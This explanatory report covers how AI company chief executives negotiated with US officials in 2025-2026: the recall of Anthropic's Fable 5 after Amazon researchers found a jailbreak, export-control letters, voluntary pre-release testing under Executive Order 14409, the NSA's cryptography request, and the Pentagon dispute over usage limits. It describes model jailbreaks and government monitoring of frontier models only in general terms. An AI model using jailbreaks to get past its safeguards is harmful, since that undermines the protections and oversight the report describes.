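# How AI company chiefs negotiate with governments, and what their access changes

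## What does it mean for the head of an AI company to deal with a government in person?

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had three phone calls with about half a dozen senior US officials, including the Treasury and Commerce Secretaries. They wanted him to withdraw Fable 5, a model Anthropic had put on sale three days earlier, because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. Amodei answered that the bypass was narrow, but this did not persuade the officials, according to Cai and Haslett (2026) in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a report for Politico.

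Large companies usually deal with governments through government affairs staff, the employees and hired lobbyists whose regular job is talking to officials and legislators. Dealing in person means the chief executive, or a founder or president who can commit the company in the same way, reaches a senior official directly and gets a hearing before the official decides. "Access" means the ability to do this. Someone sent in the chief's place can explain a product, but can rarely agree on the spot to take it off the market.

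The products in question are frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. US law gives the term no fixed public meaning. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The threshold is a classified measure of hacking ability, and the order contains no public definition, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out.

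A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, for example to get help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) separates universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrow ones that work only in specific circumstances. The distinction suits the company because it makes any single finding look less serious. But *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) notes that many security experts agree that every current model is open to some form of jailbreaking and that nobody has a technical fix. If so, no company can meet an official's demand for a model that no one can jailbreak, and the two sides are left to argue about how serious a jailbreak has to be to matter.

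### Four roles

A company chief can deal with a government as a witness or adviser, a lobbyist, a supplier, or a negotiating party whose consent the government wants.

A witness or adviser tells officials something they want to know and leaves the decision to them. On 11 June 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak his researchers had found. Herrera and Nolan report that he also raised concerns about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

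A lobbyist tries to change policy. In the spring of 2026, Sam Altman's OpenAI published an industrial policy paper proposing ideas from tax reform to a four-day working week, while Amodei's Anthropic pressed for audits of AI's effect on jobs and for stricter export controls. Government affairs staff, such as Chris Lehane at OpenAI and Sarah Heck at Anthropic, do much of this work. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* criticizes the results, arguing that companies can propose sweeping ideas they know will not be adopted and still claim to have warned Washington.

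As a supplier, the chief negotiates the terms on which the company sells to the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A supplier can also refuse a customer's terms, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei did the following winter.

The calls of 12 June show a company chief negotiating directly with officials. The officials could legally force Fable 5 off the market, but they spent hours trying to get Amodei to withdraw it himself. The two sides disagree about what happened. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model and that he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to act and had received no earlier warning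 of a national security threat.

One person can hold several of these roles at once, which makes their advice hard to judge. Jassy was advising the Treasury about a product from a company that Amazon had backed with at least $13 billion. Amodei knew more about Fable 5's safeguards than anyone else on the call, and he had the most to lose from a recall.

### How the dealings changed after 2023

The witness role came first. On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. When a senator asked whether he might run such an agency, Altman replied that he loved his current job. He had no deal to negotiate that day, and Congress did not create the agency.

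Two months later, on 21 July 2023, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test models for security risks before release, to share what they learned about those risks, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The commitments were voluntary, and no statute let officials demand them.

From 2025 the dealings grew more frequent and the stakes larger:

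- **January 2025:** Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a data-centre venture with planned investment of up to $500 billion.
- **August 2025:** Nvidia, the chip maker that Jensen Huang runs, agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences.
- **Early 2026:** The Pentagon and Amodei failed to agree on contract terms, and the administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
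- **April 2026:** Anthropic released Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, to 12 selected partners after coordinating with US security agencies.
- **12 June 2026:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, which he eased on 30 June, by the account of Bove (2026).
- **17 June 2026:** Altman and Amodei both sat at a table with Trump and other leaders at the G7 summit in Évian, France.
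- **29 September 2026:** Trump and six company chiefs signed a voluntary accord on safety at the White House.

The September accord looks much like the commitments of July 2023, and two of its signatories, Amodei and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had also represented their companies at Biden's event. The new text goes further on checking, because the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it. In November the administration still had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

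### Who sits on the government side

No single US department is in charge of frontier AI, so a chief who wants a decision must find out who can make it. A source told Axios that the June dispute involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes who held influence that month.

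| Office, and its head in June 2026 | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department (Howard Lutnick), with its export bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (Jeffrey Kessler) | Demand an export licence for a named product, then grant or refuse it |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, inside Commerce (Chris Fall) | Test models under voluntary agreements and advise on whether a fix is good enough |
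| Treasury (Scott Bessent) | No direct oversight of AI testing; influence through the president, and through banks' fear of AI-driven attacks |
| National Cyber Director (Sean Cairncross) | Run technical talks with companies and coordinate cyber policy from the White House |
| National Security Agency | Check a reported jailbreak; set and apply the classified test in Executive Order 14409 |
| Pentagon (Pete Hegseth) | Buy or stop buying; label a supplier a security risk |
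| White House chief of staff (Susie Wiles) | Open or close the line to the president and settle which official leads |

Formal powers are a poor guide to which officials a chief should call. Bessent had no authority over model testing, but he heard Jassy's warning, and he had earlier worked with Wiles to reopen contact with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute. Sources told Axios that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross had been too slow. CAISI has no power to block a release, but when its staff and the NSA judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate in June, Anthropic had to make more before the models could return, a US official told Axios.

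Responsibility for AI within the government has already shifted, and a company that had built its relationships at Commerce in the spring would have had to start again by the autumn. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force that he called the "Super Intelligence Force". It reports to Trump and Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. CAISI has been renamed CAISSI. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page from its parent institute, NIST, presents it as industry's main point of contact for testing. It has a budget of $10 million a year and, as of early November, had no permanent director. The administration also planned to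 move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information.

### What the government can do, and how fast

The quickest tool is the export control directive, a Commerce Department order that requires a licence before a named technology reaches foreign persons. An agency that wants a new rule normally publishes a draft and takes comments, which can take months. According to Lawfare, Commerce can skip that process by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes the licence requirement at once. Officials had sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment for China, according to Just Security. The letter to Anthropic was the first known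 use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

An order about foreigners could shut a product down for Americans too because of the deemed export rule. Under this rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The licence requirement therefore covered foreign users inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic's own non-American employees. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and both models were offline by ten. Defying the order would have risked civil and criminal penalties.

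The rule may not reach this far. The letter put the licence requirement on the models, but someone who uses a model online receives only its answers, never the model itself. An essay for the Harvard Law Review notes that the export bureau itself has said potential access does not amount to the "release" of a technology. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", but Lawfare found at least a plausible legal framework. The argument is of limited use to a chief dealing with the government by telephone over a single evening, because a court case takes far longer.

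A supply-chain risk designation bars a supplier's products from military work, including the work that contractors do for the Pentagon. The supplier can still sell to everyone else, though a firm with defence contracts may drop the product altogether. Before 2026 the government had never designated an American business this way. Anthropic is challenging its designation, which Lawfare calls legally dubious, in court.

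The government ordinarily uses the same leverage through procurement, writing conditions into its contracts as any large customer does. The Pentagon, for example, wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Talks over such terms can run for months, but walking away is quicker. When the talks with Anthropic failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models.

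The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president compel a company to supply the government and to put government orders ahead of its other business. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. It usually has two or three weeks to accept an order or give a lawful ground for rejecting it. In October 2023, Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their largest models, an order that Trump revoked in January 2025. The drafters had steel and aircraft parts in mind, and it is unclear whether the government could use the act to make a company rewrite a model's safeguards.

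Voluntary pre-release testing is formally the mildest instrument. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. Under Executive Order 14409, participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before its first release to trusted partners, so the direct effect is delay. The White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in early August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A chief deciding whether to take part knew that Commerce could send a letter. An administration official said in June that any future model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the government before release. At the start of July, OpenAI was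 holding back its newest model, GPT-5.6, while its staff talked to officials every day.

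## Why do officials negotiate with company chiefs instead of only regulating them?

OpenAI did not legally need permission to release GPT-5.6, but under pressure from the administration it first offered the model only to partners the government had vetted, an arrangement it did not want as "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). Congress has passed no licensing law for frontier models. Such a law would have left less to negotiate, because officials would have either granted or refused a licence. But officials would still need to know what a model can do before applying the law to it, and the companies hold most of that knowledge.

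### The companies know what the models can do

Frontier AI is the first technology of its importance to arise outside government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Private firms developed it, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons themselves. An official who wants to know what an unreleased model can do therefore has to ask the company training it, or persuade the company to hand the model over for testing.

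The Trump administration took office promising to stay out of the AI industry's way, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that finds complicated software flaws and works out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time an attacker needs. Anthropic says it has found thousands of flaws with Mythos, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The number of partners with access grew from 12 to roughly 200, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*. The headline's claim comes from Senate testimony, and nobody has independently confirmed it. But government specialists had been using Mythos to look for flaws since April, and the results seriously worried officials, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, which draws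 on The Economist.

The Treasury took an interest in Mythos because banks run on software. Axios reported that Bessent told Wiles, the White House chief of staff, that he feared what the model could do to the financial sector, and that she was receptive. The NSA was interested because it breaks into foreign systems and defends American ones, and a model like Mythos helps with both. By early May the administration was reportedly planning to vet frontier models before release. Scaling Laws' podcast episode *An "FDA for AI" at the White House?* (2026) discusses the plan with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser.

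Officials learned of these abilities because Anthropic announced them and let the government try the model. A law could require companies to disclose such abilities, but its drafters have to know roughly what to ask for.

### Expertise in one office, authority in another

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap": the officials who understand frontier models best have little authority, while those with authority lack the staff to evaluate a model. CAISI has more people who can test frontier models than any other part of the government, but it can only make recommendations. It tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, which more companies joined in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. According to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, these partnerships earned CAISI its standing as a trusted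 resource. If the companies withdrew, much of the government's expertise would soon be out of date.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is close to the president and leads the trade talks with China that gave rise to a US-China dialogue on AI, but his department doesn't usually handle AI and has few staff working on it. The National Cyber Director's office mainly deals with network defence, ransomware and state-backed hacking.

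Sources disagree about how well the NSA can judge AI models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skills and personnel to test the best models by attacking them. Asia Society considers security agencies good at judging adversaries and vulnerabilities, but less suited to interpreting a benchmark or spotting an unexpected ability. Both may be right, since VandeHei is mostly concerned with hacking and code-breaking. The Energy Department also has relevant expertise. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency has tested, in a Top Secret setting, how useful Anthropic's models would be to someone seeking nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic cooperated, and the two jointly developed filters for requests about such weapons.

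The administration caused some of the gap itself. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, complained to Politico that dismissiveness about the risks had led to "no hiring of experts", PYMNTS reported.

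A cabinet secretary with no evaluators of his own cannot easily judge a company's claim that a jailbreak is narrow. He can wait for CAISI or the NSA to assess it, or take a rival company's word. If he has only an afternoon, he can also ask the chief executive and decide whether to believe the answer.

### Powers that officials can trade

President Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing on AI developers by executive order without a statute authorizing it, and Just Security expects that courts would have stopped him at once. That leaves officials with the discretionary powers described earlier, such as export letters and procurement terms. These powers are useful in bargaining because officials can impose restrictions, threaten to impose them, or lift them in exchange for something. Doubts about the powers' legality also give both sides a reason to settle, because the government might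 lose in court and a company could go months without sales before winning.

The James Madison Institute warns that officials will use this leverage to make a wider range of demands. If a company cannot earn money from a model until the White House approves it, officials can ask for concessions in return for approval. The first concessions may serve the public, but later ones could restrict the model's answers.

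The speed of events also favours negotiation over regulation. *Claude Fable* (Schneider, 2026) recounts that Fable 5 went live on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, counted six model releases in one three-month period. If the government had held each of those models for 90 days, as an early draft of the June order allowed, it could have been holding all six at once. With so little time, officials want to talk to the chief, who can commit the company, rather than a lobbyist, who would have to call the chief first.

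The government is also a customer for the models it worries about. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA obtained carve-outs with Anthropic and uses versions of Mythos, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, has labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A regulator can accept a company's decision to stop selling a dangerous product, but the NSA would lose a tool it uses, so it has to maintain a working relationship with the people who make it.

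### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The administration's main attempt at a regular procedure nearly failed because of a phone call. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to watch Trump sign the order the following afternoon. It cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, who had left his White House post for an advisory council, had phoned the president that morning and "derailed it", one official said. He reportedly argued that voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one, but they thought the risk was worth taking and pointed out that the draft expressly ruled out licensing.

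Trump signed a revised version twelve days later. The draft had allowed the government to have a model for up to 90 days before other partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final text allows up to 30. It also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the drafters of the testing scheme must consult, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

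The text of Executive Order 14409, which appears as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, deals mostly with the government's own computers. Its main deadlines were these:

| Task | Who had to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the defences of military and civilian government networks | Pentagon; Homeland Security | 2 July |
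| Set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, which companies may join | Treasury, with the NSA and others | 2 July |
| Develop a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold for "covered frontier models" | Treasury, NSA and Homeland Security; the NSA director decides which models count | 1 August |
| Design a voluntary framework with AI developers | Treasury, NSA and Homeland Security | 1 August |

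Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered, submit it for the 30-day review, and help choose the partners who get it next. Participation is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for staying out. One clause states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order also requires Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks obtain AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, so the government is spreading the same models it wants to inspect. The order doesn't change any of the powers agencies hold under other laws, and ten days after the signing, Lutnick used one of them against Anthropic.

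### What became of the voluntary process

By 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as involuntary preapproval in practice, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on OpenAI's new model. In mid-July, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, Anthropic had itself chosen who could use Mythos, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. Both partner lists now needed government approval, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House maintained that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

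The order had invited developers to choose early users together with the government. After June, developers knew what could happen to a company that turned officials down, which made the invitation hard to refuse even though the order's text had not changed.

Officials also negotiated the framework's text with companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and sent back edits. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that the administration met privately with AI companies on 4 August, the day after it announced that the framework was finished. Five Democratic senators asked which standards and legal authority the administration was relying on, who decides, and what a company can do if it disagrees. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Developers of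 open-source models had mostly not been shown it, which Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* gave the large companies a head start.

The text was still secret on 13 October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating companies could still share models with foreign governments. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent had seats on Clayton's force by 13 October. In December, VandeHei wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examined unreleased models more closely than the public knew. He named neither the models nor his sources. If he is right, the government, with the companies' cooperation, now does much of what the order expressly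 does not authorize.

### The cryptography request

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a practical amount of time. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress on such problems than expected. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

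On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Only a small team coordinating closely with the agency was to do any further work, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also heard that the administration had asked for a pause, but could not establish whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The NSA has since disputed these reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

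Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) answered with a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. They saw no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

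Outsiders could not check this. In a notice on 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, had reported no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

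If the reports are accurate, the NSA asked because there was little it could order. It can decide which models count as covered, but that authority does not let it stop research. An export control directive might have kept the findings from foreign nationals, but American researchers could have carried on. The agency had also learned of the weaknesses from the companies, and if it had punished them for reporting the first discovery, they might not have reported the next one. It seems to have got secrecy and a say over timing, but it is unclear whether it got the pause in research.

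### Need, habit or lobbying?

The cryptography case, the testing agreements and the NSA's use of Mythos all fit the view that officials negotiate because the state needs the firms. But a government that felt its dependence keenly would have tried to reduce it, whereas this one dismissed CAISI's new head and put a label on a supplier that its own spies rely on. Need also doesn't explain why the chief has to take part in the talks, since engineers can pass on technical knowledge and usually do.

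Another view is that the firms sought this role, and they did influence details such as the shorter testing period and the July edits. But their chiefs were asking for something quite different from what they got. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each published a plan for regulating frontier models within five weeks in the summer of 2026. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, modeled on the aviation regulator. Hassabis wants a standards body funded by the industry and supervised by the government, and Altman wants an international forum that certifies countries and companies. Critics fear regulatory capture, since large companies can afford a complicated certification process and start-ups often cannot. Still, any of these plans would replace much of the private bargaining with published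 standards. It is also hard to see why Anthropic would have sought an arrangement that took its best product off the market.

This administration may prefer to deal in person. That would explain its sudden reversals better than anything else, but it would not explain all of the negotiations. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the administration's AI policy depends on whoever spoke to the president last, and the cancelled signing in May is good evidence for that. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, describes "deal-by-deal reactions" without a clear standard. But Biden also gathered seven companies at the White House in 2023, and his administration signed the first testing agreements a year later. The cryptography talks don't fit this explanation either, because they went on quietly for months and involved the NSA and CAISI.

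Officials under other presidents have also called in company chiefs when time was short. On 13 October 2008, during the financial crisis, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson summoned the heads of nine large banks and told them to accept a combined $125 billion of government capital. All nine agreed that day. Paulson's talking points included a warning that regulators would require unwilling banks to take the money anyway. As with Fable 5, officials wanted consent within hours and had a threat ready in case they did not get it.

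The two cases differ in what backed the threat. Congress had authorized the money ten days before Paulson's meeting, and bank regulators had long-established legal powers and examiners who knew the banks' books. The meeting sped up something the government already had the law and staff to do, and the Treasury announced the terms the next day. The officials who called Amodei had an export rule of uncertain scope and a jailbreak report from another company. Trump's habits help explain why a single call can upset a policy, and lobbying explains some of the terms. But even a president who disliked personal dealing would have had to ask the companies what their models could do, and would have had no licensing law to apply to the answer.

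## What happened when the Pentagon and Anthropic's chief could not agree on terms?

By February 2026 Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was the only frontier AI running on the US military's classified systems. Intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon recorded no supply-chain risk in any of these dealings before March 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

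Anthropic allowed the military more than it allowed ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Anthropic treated both prohibitions as red lines, but it could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

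### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and agree that the department and its contractors could use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines.

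Amodei handled the talks himself. From 4 December he exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The tone was polite. In a detailed email on 15 January, Amodei wrote that he wanted the limits because he knew how the models behave and where they fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

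Hegseth had already made a compromise harder by ordering his department, on 9 January, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Exempting Anthropic would have required an exception to his own policy.

Another grievance arose from the military's use of Claude, through the data-analytics contractor Palantir, in the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 15 February The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role, and Pentagon officials took this as resistance to military use, according to Metz, in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised such concerns. Michael later told the district court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about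 ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The Pentagon's case is about accountability. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, but no voter chose Dario Amodei. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company's AI tech*, a senior Pentagon official argued that the military had issued only lawful orders and was itself responsible for using Claude legally. In a comparison quoted in *Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises of its five-year existence* (Kahn, 2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein said that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly.

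The Pentagon also had a practical worry about needing a supplier's permission. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. This arrangement would have allowed exceptions, but a commander cannot plan an operation that depends on the company answering a call.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable to power them, and he would not knowingly sell a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said he had offered to help make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not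 caught up with what AI can do, so a promise to obey the law protects people less than it appears to.

The two red lines need different defences. The F-35 comparison does little to weaken the case for the first, because aircraft makers also tell an air force what a jet cannot safely do. It does more to weaken the case for the second, which is mainly a judgement about what the government should be allowed to do, although Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Elected officials have a better claim than a company to make that judgement for the country. But a company that declines to take part does not stop the government from acting, since it can buy from a rival.

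Rozenshtein wanted Congress to write the rules rather than leave them to haggling "between a defense secretary and a startup CEO".

### The meeting of 24 February

On Tuesday 24 February, Amodei and Sarah Heck, his head of policy, met Hegseth. The secretary brought his deputy, his top lawyer, his chief spokesman and two under secretaries, one of them Michael. By Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to tampering. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it.

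Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. A senior defence official called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source said it was cordial, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*.

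Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated his company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. The threats are compatible if the danger came from the restrictions, since compulsion would have removed them. But the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. A government that believed this would be unlikely to want to force the company to keep supplying its weapons planners.

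Both sides had some leverage. A defence official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking only because "we need them and we need them now". Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought Anthropic's bargaining power was limited because Google, xAI and Meta had been willing to accept the policy. The contract was small for a company that investors valued at $380 billion. Anthropic was far more worried about the label, because it could drive away other customers.

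### Refusal and designation

The Pentagon sent new contract language overnight before Thursday 26 February. Anthropic said the changes made "virtually no progress" on either red line (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026). A company spokesperson said the apparent compromise came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). Amodei published his refusal that Thursday. Michael wrote on X that Amodei was a liar with a "God-complex".

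At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Just after five, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the supply-chain designation, and declared that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

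Read literally, Hegseth's last sentence would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which are among its biggest investors and also work for the Pentagon. Rozenshtein told Metz that it was "flatly illegal". The formal letter was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

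Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his notice on 4 March. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive the written determination until 19 March. Some later reports date the designation to April, probably because of an 8 April court order in which judges declined to suspend it. The text of that order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) also gives 3 March as the date of Hegseth's decision.

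The effects spread beyond the military. The federal housing finance regulator and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped Claude within a day or so. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company told the district court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

### The disputed wording and OpenAI's contract

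The district court's account of the talks does not quote the draft clauses that Amodei and Michael exchanged. Press reports say a clause on analyzing bulk data was a sticking point, and Amodei explained in his refusal why such a clause would matter. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, but a capable model could combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei considered this mass surveillance, and an "all lawful uses" clause would have allowed the Pentagon to ask Claude to do it.

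The Pentagon answered that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. That settles the matter only if "surveillance" includes analyzing data the government has bought. Otherwise, both sides could oppose mass surveillance and still disagree about what Claude would be doing.

Sam Altman opened talks with the Pentagon the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. He said OpenAI shared Amodei's two concerns, and he urged officials not to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because doing so would damage the Pentagon's relations with the rest of the industry. Hours after Amodei's deadline passed, Altman announced a deal.

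OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused, which let the Pentagon use its systems for any lawful purpose. In return, OpenAI said, it could build technical guardrails into those systems to uphold its safety principles. Three days later it announced an amendment, quoted by Metz, stating that its systems "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that defence intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use its technology, though nothing prevents a separate agreement with them.

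The amendment is broader than Anthropic's red line because it is not limited to "mass" surveillance, but the word "intentionally" also makes it weaker. Legal experts told Metz that the Pentagon could accidentally collect Americans' data while monitoring foreigners and still analyse it under the contract. The guardrails may not prevent this, since they do not always work as designed.

Neither company could do much about a breach. Rozenshtein pointed out that OpenAI could cancel its service and sue for damages, but could not force the government to comply with the agreement. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it would have had trouble even detecting a violation of its red lines.

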